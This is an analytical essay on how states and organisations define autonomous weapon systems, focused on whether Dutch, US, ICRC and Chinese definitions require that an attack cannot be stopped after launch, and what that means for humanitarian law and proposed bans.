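# Why definitions of autonomous weapons ask whether an attack can be stopped after launch

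## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to stop one?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting means picking out a particular target, and engaging means applying force to it. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored description (the "target profile") of, say, a type of tank. The person who activated it does not choose which object triggers the strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will happen. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons. It also counts the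 close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait over an area for a target and destroy themselves in the strike. A missile that only steers itself to a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon.

Many states and organisations define autonomous weapons only by their ability to attack without further human involvement. The ICRC (2026) describes them as weapons that "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, uses nearly the same wording and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Other definitions also require that no human can stop the attack after launch, a condition usually called the termination criterion below. Two Dutch advisory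 bodies included this condition in their 2015 definition, and China lists "impossibility for termination" among the features of the weapons it has in mind.

The extra condition changes which real weapons count as autonomous. The Goalkeeper, a gun system on Dutch frigates, finds and destroys incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches. It is an autonomous weapon system under the American definition but not under the Dutch one, because the operator can intervene. This is puzzling, since the gun finds its targets and fires at them in the same way whether or not anyone can stop it.

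Governments argue over these definitions mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. The treaty deals with weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, and has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 on what the talks call lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017 and is also open to states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, and the group adopted a set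 in September 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. The Dutch government has told its parliament that, for this reason, some states and civil society groups want to move to another forum, as happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

### The stages of an attack

A loitering munition that hunts radar installations, for example, attacks in seven stages, and a human has fewer options as the attack proceeds.

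| Stage | What happens | What a human can do, given the means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to deploy | A commander sets an objective, chooses a weapon and considers the risk to civilians | Choose another weapon, or none; fix the type of target, the area and the duration |
| Activation | A person puts the weapon into a state in which it needs no further input | Hold back, or change the settings |
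| Launch | The munition leaves its launcher | Hold fire |
| Search | The munition flies a pattern while its sensors scan the area | Recall, divert or disable it |
| Selection | A sensor reading matches the target profile | Reject the target |
| Engagement | The munition dives at the target | Break off the dive |
| Impact | The warhead explodes | Nothing about this strike |

Stopping a weapon after launch requires an abort capability, the technical means to call off, divert or disable it before impact. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, the Israeli Harpy munition has no such capability, so its operators cannot halt an attack after activation. They know the type of target, the search area and the time limit, but not which radar the Harpy will hit.

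The order of the stages varies. A ship's gun searches for and selects a target before it fires, so its operator may have a last chance to stop it before a round leaves the barrel. Activation can also be hard to place. A German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War ran for 400 metres before it switched on the microphones it used to follow the sound of a ship's propeller. The ICRC defines activation as the point from which a system no longer requires human intervention to select and engage targets. The crew had done everything the torpedo required of them by the time it was launched, so under this definition its activation came no later than launch, even though its sensors were still off. Some definitions count from activation and others from launch, and these can be far apart, since a ship's gun may stand activated for a long time before it fires.

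AIV/CAVV point out that humans still make the real decision to use force, but earlier, when a commander deploys and activates the weapon, and that the weapon then only carries out rules made by humans. "Selection" in this sense means that a reading matches a profile. Armed forces often divide the process more finely, into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommend that a definition state which of these steps the machine performs alone. They consider it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a human has identified than to find the target on its own.

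### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject sorts weapons by the place of the human in the "loop", the process of selecting and engaging targets. In the scheme that AIV/CAVV use, a human is *in the loop* when a person has selected the target and the weapon only engages it, as with guided missiles. Operators can retarget the latest Tomahawk cruise missile in flight. They cannot retarget a fire-and-forget weapon, a guided weapon that needs no further input after launch, but it belongs to the same group because a human chose its target. A weapon can therefore be impossible to stop after launch without being autonomous. The US Department of Defense likewise classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

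A human is *on the loop* when the weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can intervene. The Dutch report gives the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air-defence system as examples, and the American directive calls such weapons operator-supervised. A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon selects its own targets and nobody can halt the attack after activation, as with the Harpy, the standard example.

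This scheme therefore uses two tests. The line between "in" and "on" the loop depends on who selects the target, and the line between "on" and "out of" the loop depends on whether a human can stop the weapon. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, draws the second line differently. It places a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself. It also places the American Phalanx, a ship-defence gun, and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop, because a human's ability to monitor and react falls so far behind the machine's. AIV/CAVV, by contrast, leave Iron Dome outside their class of autonomous weapons. *Warfare* also puts a self-aiming rifle on the loop although a human has to select its target, which would mean a human in the loop under the Dutch scheme.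 Because definitions differ in this way, "out of the loop" does not always mean that nobody can stop the weapon.

AIV/CAVV also describe a "wider loop", meaning the whole targeting process, which in NATO runs from the commander's objectives through the choice of targets and weapons to an assessment afterwards. Humans remain in this wider loop even for the Harpy, although they have left the narrow one.

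### What "without human intervention" can mean

Nearly every definition contains the phrase "without human intervention" or something close to it. The phrase can mean that the weapon needs no intervention, that nobody intervenes, or that nobody can intervene.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode *needs* no intervention, because the machine can shoot down a missile without input from its operator, though the operator can override it. If the operator watches a missile approach, sees nothing wrong and leaves the controls alone, then *nobody intervenes*. That describes a single engagement, and the next may be different. When a Harpy is over its search area, *nobody can* intervene, because of how the machine is built and how it is connected to people.

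If nobody can intervene after a weapon is activated, then nobody does, and if the weapon still strikes, it evidently needed no help. The reverse does not hold, because the Patriot needs no help but its operator can still step in. A definition that only requires a weapon to need no help therefore covers the most weapons, and one that requires that nobody can intervene covers the fewest.

A definition's wording usually shows whether its drafters meant that a weapon needs no human intervention, that nobody intervenes, or that nobody can. The American definition covers a weapon that "can select and engage" targets without further intervention, so it describes a weapon that doesn't need intervention. So does the definition of LAWS that the GGE agreed in 2026, quoted by Lundgren and Wood, which covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human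 operating the system. The ICRC paper of 2025 omits "can" and describes weapons that "select and engage" without human intervention, which it explains as force triggered by sensor readings after a human has activated the system. Taken literally, that is closest to "nobody intervenes". It cannot mean "nobody can", because the same paper reports that almost all existing autonomous weapon systems are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene. Excluding supervised weapons would leave little in the paper's category besides mines and a few munitions.

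### What "stopping" can mean

"Stop" is also imprecise. It can mean cancelling one engagement, so that the weapon does not strike the target it has selected. It can mean recalling the weapon or diverting it to another target or a harmless place, as with a Tomahawk in flight. It can also mean disabling the whole system, so that it selects and engages nothing.

The difference matters when time is short. AIV/CAVV concede that the operators of a Goalkeeper or a Patriot may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, but they can shut the system down afterwards and can intervene if the software malfunctions or someone attacks it electronically. AIV/CAVV consider this enough to put a human on the loop. However, shutting the system down after a wrong engagement prevents only later ones, so it can't protect the crew of an aircraft already hit. The US Department of Defense sets a somewhat stricter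 test for an operator-supervised weapon, whose design must let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which still allows some damage. The department's directive also requires clear procedures for switching system functions on and off, so it treats ending an engagement and deactivating a system as different capabilities.

Whether an attack can be stopped also depends on which object a person is supposed to stop. An operator can stop a gun from firing but cannot recall shells already fired. A loitering munition is both weapon and projectile, so switching it off in time saves the target. A drafter who writes that "the attack cannot be stopped after launch" has to specify whether this refers to the gun or the shells, because it is true only of the shells.

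Some weapons stop without a human command. The American directive requires a system that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or seek further input from an operator. Designers can also make a weapon destroy itself, or deactivate itself after a set time. These mechanisms may limit the harm a weapon does, but they respond only to conditions that someone foresaw, so a weapon that relies on a timer could still attack a radar after a school bus has parked beside it.

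### The law behind the wish to stop, and the uses of the criterion

Much of the argument for keeping a human able to stop an attack rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires the parties to a war to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing suitable weapons and methods, giving warning where circumstances permit, and, under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, cancelling or suspending an attack that proves unlawful. These duties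 fall on people, and the facts they depend on can change quickly. For example, the ICRC notes that a civilian vehicle requisitioned by an army to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used for that purpose. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon system must therefore judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

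Drafters can use the termination criterion in several ways. They can put it in the definition, so that the term, and any rules attached to it, cover only weapons that nobody can stop. They can use it as a ground for prohibition, so that states may not develop or use such weapons, even if the definition itself is much broader. They can also make it a design requirement, so that whoever builds an autonomous weapon has to give it an abort capability. The ICRC takes this last approach. It defines autonomous weapon systems broadly, including supervised ones, and then asks for a rule that users be able, as far as feasible, to supervise them, intervene in time and deactivate them. Where that is not feasible, it asks for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism.

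## Why did the Dutch definition say that an attack cannot be stopped?

In April 2015 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers requested a joint report on autonomous weapons from AIV, the Advisory Council on International Affairs, and CAVV, the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law. The ministers' questions included what such weapons could do for the armed forces, who would be accountable for mistakes, and how to view a proposed moratorium. Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, had called for the moratorium in 2013, to last until states agreed on a framework. States had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, so AIV/CAVV wrote one for their October 2015 report.

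Under the Dutch definition, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets "matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention, after a human has decided to deploy it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped" by a person.

AIV/CAVV give no separate argument for the last clause, but they thought any workable definition had to distinguish clearly between existing weapons with autonomous functions and future autonomous weapons. The definition draws that distinction mostly through the last clause. The Goalkeeper and the Patriot already choose their own targets, so a definition based on target selection alone would include them. AIV/CAVV also thought that a ship could not defend itself against incoming missiles without such a system. A moratorium on every weapon that selects its own targets would therefore have covered the Dutch navy's missile defences.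 Avoiding this is an obvious advantage of a narrow definition, though AIV/CAVV don't give it as a reason for the clause.

The clause separates existing weapons from future ones imperfectly, because the Harpy was already in service and meets the definition. AIV/CAVV say two other existing weapons share most of the Harpy's characteristics: sensor-fused munitions, which detect a vehicle with their own sensors and then fire at it, and the Brimstone anti-armour missile.

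The idea behind the clause came from the "loop" scheme, for which AIV/CAVV cite a 2015 working paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. AIV/CAVV reserved the name "autonomous weapon" for the scheme's last category, in which the human is out of the loop. They also claimed that their definition reflected those of Human Rights Watch, the ICRC, the Special Rapporteur and the US Department of Defense. The claim is hard to accept for the US definition, which also covers supervised weapons.

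### What each clause does

The "predefined criteria" limit the definition to weapons whose type of target a human has chosen in advance, such as enemy aircraft or tanks. AIV/CAVV use the term *fully* autonomous weapon for one that would learn from experience, make its own rules and select targets that nobody had programmed. It would run the entire targeting process, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of deployment. AIV/CAVV thought it unlikely that anyone would develop such a weapon within the next few decades, and saw no reason why a state would want to. Under their 2015 terminology, the Harpy was an autonomous weapon, but no fully autonomous weapon existed.

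The "human decision to deploy" concerns how people use the weapon rather than how it works, and it belongs to an argument about responsibility. Human Rights Watch and others had objected that if a weapon selects its own targets, no individual can be held responsible for its violations of the law. AIV/CAVV replied that responsibility shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon and potentially to the person who activates it. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk of a war crime can be liable for it. AIV/CAVV's example is a commander who uses an autonomous weapon in a type of situation its makers did not develop it for.

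The definition includes a human decision to deploy the weapon, so for every weapon that meets it, somebody made that decision. This settles part of the argument about responsibility by definition. AIV/CAVV themselves imagine a future in which computers take over command functions and activate autonomous weapons by accident. Those weapons would fall outside the definition because no human decided to deploy them, and the question of who was responsible would remain.

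The word "understanding" adds a condition about what the commander knows. This knowledge matters because AIV/CAVV regard activation as "the last moment at which distinction, proportionality and precaution can be considered". They conclude that the interval between activation and strike calls for more restraint, and that a commander cannot later use that interval to excuse consequences that were hard to foresee. A commander who expected to be able to call the weapon back might reasonably launch it on less information.

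Taken literally, though, the phrase oddly excludes some weapons that nobody can stop. If an operator launches a loitering munition with a working radio link and the enemy then jams the link, nobody can stop the munition any more. But it would not be an autonomous weapon, because the operator deployed it on the understanding that it could be stopped. The Dutch wording that the government later quoted has no such phrase. It describes a weapon with which a human can no longer intervene to stop the attack, and the jammed munition could arguably meet that description. The "understanding" may therefore come partly from the translation into English, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

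### Human control before the launch

The subtitle of the 2015 report is *The Need for Meaningful Human Control*, which seems to sit badly with a weapon that nobody can stop. AIV/CAVV reconcile the two by looking for control in the whole targeting process, and above all in the decision to deploy. They adopt three components of meaningful human control from Horowitz and Scharre:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
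- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and its users have proper training.

None of these requires the ability to abort an attack. A human role at the last moment does not guarantee control either. According to AIV/CAVV, an operator who presses a button when it lights up, without any other information, does not exercise meaningful control. But they accept that a pilot can lawfully decide to fire at an aircraft he cannot see, because his instruments tell him enough about it.

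The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental organisation, had asked for much more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. AIV/CAVV answered that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern, advanced weapons can be redirected or called off in flight.

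This answer shows that armies have long used weapons they could not recall, but it is less convincing as a defence of the Harpy. A catapult crew chose where to aim and the stone landed moments later, whereas a Harpy's operators do not know which radar it will attack, and the situation on the ground has more time to change before it strikes. AIV/CAVV partly concede this elsewhere in the report by citing the British organisation Article 36, which argues that human control decreases when a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with broader target parameters, or among more people and objects that might match those parameters.

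AIV/CAVV's remedy is to allow autonomous weapons only where it is almost certain that their use will not violate IHL. They expect this condition to be easiest to meet at sea, under water, in the air and in sparsely populated areas. They acknowledge the duty to cancel unlawful attacks, but they predicted that for the next ten years weapons would, in the vast majority of cases, be unable to detect by themselves that an attack had become unlawful. If the human cannot intervene and the weapon cannot detect the problem, nobody can cancel the attack, and civilians' protection depends entirely on how well the commander chose the place and time.

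### The government's response of 2016

The foreign and defence ministers, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), gave the cabinet's reply in March 2016 in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*. They supported the definition and the concept of meaningful human control, and agreed that this concept needed no new legislation. They acknowledged that people can no longer intervene once the weapon is in use, but stressed that people program the characteristics of its targets, decide whether to deploy it and assess the effects afterwards.

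The ministers also agreed that the Dutch armed forces could use autonomous weapons, provided that humans kept meaningful control. Given the definition, this means that the Dutch government was willing in principle in 2016 to use weapons that nobody could stop after launch. It used the termination criterion to classify weapons as autonomous, not to judge whether they were acceptable.

The ministers, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, did reject in advance the development and use of *fully* autonomous weapons, because they believed a state could not meet its obligations under international law with them. But they agreed with the advisers that a moratorium was not feasible, and noted that only five of the 121 members of the CCW had supported one at its latest meeting on the subject.

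The ministers treated the definition as unfinished. AIV/CAVV had urged the government to seek international agreement on a definition as soon as possible, and the Netherlands had already proposed in November 2015 that the CCW set up a group of governmental experts. The proposal did not get enough support because some states thought it was too early. The ministers promised to keep working towards a common definition at the next expert meeting, in April 2016, and to propose a guide there on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Their two ministries were also funding doctoral research on meaningful human control.

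### The 2021 report and its two kinds of autonomy

In June 2020 the government asked for an update, partly to prepare for the CCW's review conference at the end of 2021. In the new report, AIV/CAVV expressly kept the 2015 definition, including the termination criterion. They dropped the "loop" terms, which they thought had not helped the international talks. They now divided weapons into "semi-autonomous" systems, over which humans have some control, and "fully autonomous" systems, over which humans have none.

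In 2015 they had seen no need for new legislation, but in 2021 they asked the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, possibly in a new protocol to the CCW, and further regulation of semi-autonomous ones. They argued for the ban on the grounds that existing law already implicitly rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these weapons cannot apply the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution by themselves. They still considered a moratorium inappropriate, partly because much of the technology comes from civilian industry.

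It is unclear what "fully autonomous" now means. In one passage AIV/CAVV describe systems that teach themselves rules and attack when no human takes part or when no human can intervene, "and thus without meaningful human control". If the emphasis is on the self-taught rules, this is still the imaginary weapon of 2015. But "and thus" suggests that a weapon lacks meaningful human control because nobody can intervene. In 2015 AIV/CAVV had argued the opposite, that people could control an unstoppable weapon through the decision to deploy it.

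The same problem appears in the scale of autonomy that the new report adopts from the researchers Noel Sharkey, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. At the fourth of its five levels, a weapon selects and engages targets under the supervision of a human who can override its choices and abort the attack. At the fifth, the weapon selects targets and attacks based on goals set during planning or activation, with no further human involvement. AIV/CAVV consider these weapons fully autonomous and incompatible with IHL. The description of the fifth level does not mention self-taught rules, and the level differs from the fourth in having no human supervisor who can abort the attack.

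By that standard the Harpy belongs at the fifth level. Yet the report gives it as an example of a *semi*-autonomous weapon, a category borrowed from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry. Weapons in this category cannot change their own programmed criteria, and neither could the Harpy as AIV/CAVV described it in 2015. They also cannot begin to use lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy meets this second condition only if launching it counts as human intervention, but then almost any weapon that a person has to activate would meet it too.

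| Weapon | In the 2015 report | In the 2021 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goalkeeper | Has autonomous functions but is not an autonomous weapon, since an operator can intervene | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | Autonomous; lawful in suitable circumstances, with human control over deployment | Semi-autonomous in the list of examples; fully autonomous, and so unlawful, if placed on the scale |
| A future weapon that makes its own rules | Fully autonomous; unacceptable without human control, but no moratorium for now | Fully autonomous; to be banned explicitly |

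The reports are easier to reconcile if AIV/CAVV mostly changed their labels. In 2021 they wrote that their first report had made meaningful human control a precondition for using *semi-autonomous* weapons. In that report, however, "semi-autonomous" referred to guided weapons whose targets a human had selected, and the argument about control concerned *autonomous* weapons such as the Harpy. By 2021 they seem to have been calling "semi-autonomous" what they had called "autonomous" in 2015, and to have aimed the ban at the self-directing weapon they had opposed all along. This makes their policy reasonably consistent, but it leaves the old definition of an autonomous weapon with little use, because a weapon can now meet it and still count as semi-autonomous.

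Relabelling is only part of the explanation, because AIV/CAVV had also come to care more about stopping the weapon. Their possible criteria for regulation in 2021 include a design that deactivates the weapon if it malfunctions, or if someone uses it for longer or over a larger area than planned. AIV/CAVV add that operators should be able to monitor the weapon remotely and intervene, especially when it may use lethal force. They even ask whether the option of blocking an attack is enough, or whether a human should have to approve each specific target. A weapon that let its operator stop an attack would not be autonomous under the definition they had kept.

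AIV/CAVV still held, however, that human control is spread over design, procurement and deployment, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in this process humans must exercise control. That principle would make little sense if every weapon had to remain stoppable until impact. The 2021 report therefore contains two accounts of human control, one satisfied by good decisions before launch and the other requiring the ability to intervene afterwards. AIV/CAVV do not say which prevails when a weapon meets only the first.

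### The clause disappears from Dutch policy

The proposed ban depended on a line between full and partial autonomy. In its reply of June 2022, the government found no international agreement on where to draw that line. The advisers' own treatment of the Harpy shows how hard this is. In the same year, the Netherlands joined six other European states in a common paper on autonomous weapons.

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Netherlands used a general characterisation of autonomous weapon systems that leaves out the clause about stopping an attack. The 2022 finding may explain the omission, although this is an inference. A government that wants many states to agree on rules has little reason to insist on a national definition that excludes most of the weapons other states are discussing. The clause would also have caused a problem for any rule requiring human control after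 launch, because a weapon that complied would no longer have met the definition, and the rule would not have applied to it.

The older definition still has at least one defender, the Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen, who argued for it on engineering and military grounds in her thesis. Engineers can write predefined criteria into a specification, test a weapon against them, and check whether it has a link through which someone could call it off. For officers, the decision to deploy corresponds to an existing step in NATO's targeting procedure, in which the commander decides on an attack and assigns forces to it. These merits help people who build and use a particular weapon, but they matter less to diplomats who must decide which weapons a treaty should cover.

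## What does China mean by "impossibility for termination"?

China's "impossibility for termination" is much like the condition that Dutch policy dropped, but China lists it as one of five characteristics of weapons that states might ban. It is hard to name an existing weapon that has all five. AIV/CAVV, by contrast, thought that armed forces could sometimes lawfully use weapons that met the Dutch condition.

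### From a call for a definition to five characteristics

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), written for a CCW review conference that December, did not yet discuss whether anyone could stop an autonomous weapon. In it, China argued that states had to settle the definition and scope of LAWS before anything else. China wanted a strict definition of the human role, and objected to "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague. It doubted that such weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, thought them incapable of decisions about proportionality, and supported a binding protocol on their use.

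China proposed its own definition in April 2018. Kania's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) quotes most of it, and a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, gives the condition on lethality. China repeated the definition almost word for word in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).

| Characteristic | 2018 wording | 2022 wording |
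| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | A payload sufficient to be lethal | A sufficient lethal payload "and means" |
| Autonomy | No human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task" | The same |
| Impossibility for termination | "once started there is no way to terminate the device" | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" |
| Indiscriminate effect (2022: indiscriminate killing) | The device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | The same |
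| Evolution | The device learns from its environment and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations" | The same, but "in a degree exceeding human expectations" |

The change from terminating "the device" to terminating "the operation" could matter for a weapon that someone can recall but not switch off. China gave no reason for the change, and it may only be a drafting choice.

The list's purpose changed much more than its wording. In 2018 the five characteristics described LAWS as a whole, so rules about LAWS would not have applied to a weapon that lacked one of them. In 2022 they described only the "unacceptable" part of a larger class of autonomous weapons.

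Between the two papers, China also began to say that people should be able to stop weapons. Its foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) says that weapon systems must be under human control and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time".

### Two categories and the weapons between them

In 2022, China proposed that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It suggested a legal instrument against weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That protocol, which the CCW's parties adopted in 1995, prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers for other purposes, such as guiding bombs, so the protocol is a natural model for a state that wants a narrow ban.

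China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but are always under human control. It describes them as weapons that people can use in a secure, reliable and manageable way and can suspend at any time, and that comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

A weapon can fit neither of these descriptions, because it can lack one of the five bad characteristics and still fail the test for acceptable weapons. The table below applies both descriptions to some real and imagined weapons.

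| Weapon | Characteristics of an unacceptable weapon | Place in the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goalkeeper with an operator watching | Lethality | Acceptable, if the operator really can suspend it at any time |
| Harpy | Lethality, autonomy once launched, impossibility for termination | Neither |
| Buried anti-personnel mine without a remote switch | Lethality, autonomy once laid, impossibility for termination, arguably indiscriminate killing | Neither |
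| Imagined drone that learns, attacks anyone and accepts no commands | All five | Unacceptable |
| The same drone with a stop command | All except impossibility for termination, and perhaps autonomy | Neither |

The Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon, falls into neither of China's categories. It attacks only radars that match its target profile and does not learn, so it lacks two of the five characteristics required for the ban. But it does not count as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it after launch.

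The ban covers only weapons with "no way to terminate" their operation, so any means of stopping the weapon, even one that is slow or works only within radio range, puts it outside the ban. Kania pointed out in 2018 that a failsafe for shutting the system down after a malfunction would be enough. A manufacturer could therefore keep the drone outside the ban by fitting it with a receiver for a single stop command, even if an enemy could easily jam the receiver.

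The drone would not become acceptable, because it would still attack civilians and soldiers alike, which existing law forbids. But the new instrument would not prohibit the drone, and China's scheme contains no other new prohibition.

States could close the gap in two ways. They could require every weapon that is not classed as unacceptable to pass the test for acceptable weapons. Under this strict rule, a state that owned Harpies would have to give them an abort capability or withdraw them. Or states could treat every weapon that fails the test as unacceptable, which would make the narrow ban very broad. China's wording leaves both options open. China also says that countries should decide on their own measures for acceptable weapons according to their national situation, so even the strict rule might require little of them.

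### What "not limited to" changes

China introduced the five characteristics in 2022 with the words "should include but not limited to". This wording allows more characteristics to be added, which could narrow the ban as easily as broaden it. If an unacceptable weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition reduces the number of weapons banned.

The addition would broaden the ban only if a weapon could be banned without having all five characteristics. One characteristic can't be enough by itself, because lethality would then rule out every lethal autonomous weapon, leaving none acceptable. More plausibly, the five are typical signs of an unacceptable weapon. States could then agree that a weapon is unacceptable if nobody can stop it and it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, even if it never learns anything.

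China's next paragraph makes this reading hard to defend, because it proposes the legal ban for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), also reads the list as requiring all five. So "not limited to" does not extend the ban China described, though negotiators could cite the phrase when arguing for a wider one. China invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution but not for termination, although it had not specified how fast or how reliably a stop command must work.

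### Does termination add anything to autonomy?

China's condition on autonomy already requires that no human intervene in or control the weapon at any point during its task. This seems to imply that nobody can stop the weapon, which would make the separate condition on termination redundant.

How much "impossibility for termination" adds to China's definition depends on what "absence of control" means. If the power to override a weapon counts as control, a weapon meets China's condition on autonomy only when nobody can override it, and the condition on termination adds almost nothing. If control is absent whenever nobody exercises it, a Patriot battery might count as autonomous during an engagement that its operator watches without touching the controls. The condition on termination would then exclude it, because the operator could have stopped the engagement.

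On either reading, the autonomy and termination conditions differ in two smaller ways. First, an operation may consist of several tasks. If nobody could interrupt a drone during an attack, but it contacted its base between attacks, it would be autonomous in each task, yet its crew could end the operation. Second, only the autonomy condition mentions humans. A self-destruct timer is arguably a "way to terminate the operation", so a munition with a timer but no radio link might escape the ban. It would still not be acceptable, because China requires that "human beings" be able to suspend an acceptable weapon.

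The meaning of "entire process" also depends on when a task begins. If it begins when a commander assigns it, then a human intervenes in every task, and no weapon is autonomous in China's sense. Kania seems to read the 2018 paper roughly this way, since she writes that even limited human involvement would exclude a weapon that can distinguish legitimate targets. The condition makes more sense if the task begins after activation.

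Deleting the words about termination would therefore probably change the scope of the ban very little. The words may still be useful because an engineer can test whether a weapon accepts a stop command, which is easier than establishing whether it is under human control. This reason would fit China's 2016 complaint about vague concepts, though China has not given it.

### The case for a narrow ban

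In 2022, China divided an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action. It argued that a weapon may perform some of these stages autonomously without striking indiscriminately, and that a reconnaissance drone may be highly autonomous without killing anyone. It concluded that a general prohibition could undermine countries' legitimate defence, and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

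China wanted to settle the scope before the rules because much of the technology has civilian as well as military uses, and it expected broader discussions to produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. It added that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. This is a serious argument in a forum that decides by consensus, because a narrow ban that the major powers accept may protect more people than a broad one that they block.

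China acknowledges the humanitarian danger. In 2016 it warned that LAWS would lower the threshold and cost of war and could easily kill innocent people. In 2022 it wrote that LAWS could be both a tool of national security and a humanitarian concern, and that military AI ought to reduce casualties among soldiers and protect civilians. Its proposal takes both security and humanitarian concerns into account by banning the weapons China regards as plainly inhumane and regulating the rest.

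### What the critics say

The main objection is that the ban would cover almost no real weapons. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, writes that the definition leaves out the kinds of weapons that most armed forces, including China's, are developing. She observes that no armed forces seem to want weapons that human operators could never terminate. She adds that a weapon with indiscriminate effect would already violate the principle of distinction, and that an enemy could manipulate what a weapon learned in battle.

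Kania's conclusion is convincing, but her claim about termination goes too far. Weapons that cannot be terminated already exist, including Israel's Harpy and mines that nobody can switch off. China's conditions on indiscriminate killing and evolution exclude far more existing weapons from its ban than the condition on termination does. If China removed those two conditions and kept the other three, the ban would cover the Harpy.

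China's ban could be defended as a way to outlaw a weapon before anyone wants it, as states did with blinding lasers, but such a ban is useful only if armies might someday be tempted to build the weapon. An army that expects the enemy to jam its radio links has a reason to build munitions that work without them, and such munitions could be impossible to stop. It has no obvious reason to make them attack regardless of target, and China's ban would still allow them if they lacked that characteristic.

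A better reply is based on China's description of acceptable weapons, which requires that humans be able to suspend a weapon "at any time". This is stricter than the American rule, which allows some damage before an operator ends an engagement. If taken seriously, it would exclude the Harpy and raise doubts about any defensive gun that fires faster than its operator can react. Mako acknowledges that Chinese delegates repeatedly mention human control, but thinks that in practice they mean a human who supervises the weapon rather than one who approves each target.

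The weakness of this reply is that China leaves the regulation of acceptable weapons to each country. In 2016, China argued that national weapons reviews could not resolve the concerns about LAWS, because the reviews vary from state to state and their results bind no one. Additional Protocol I obliges China to review new weapons, but Mako notes that China, much like other major powers, reveals very little about how it does so. An outsider could therefore hardly check whether a Chinese weapon met the standard China proposed.

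Mako also fears that commanders will be harder to hold responsible when a weapon is highly autonomous but has some "appropriate" human involvement. This is a less convincing objection to the power to stop an attack, because a supervisor who could have stopped an unlawful attack but didn't can at least be identified, although he may not have had enough time to act.

### Why China might prefer this definition

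Some commentators think the narrowness is deliberate. A few days after submitting its 2018 paper, China said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban should cover only their use. Stop Killer Robots (2018), a campaign for a treaty, counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. Kania reports that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of China's announcement.

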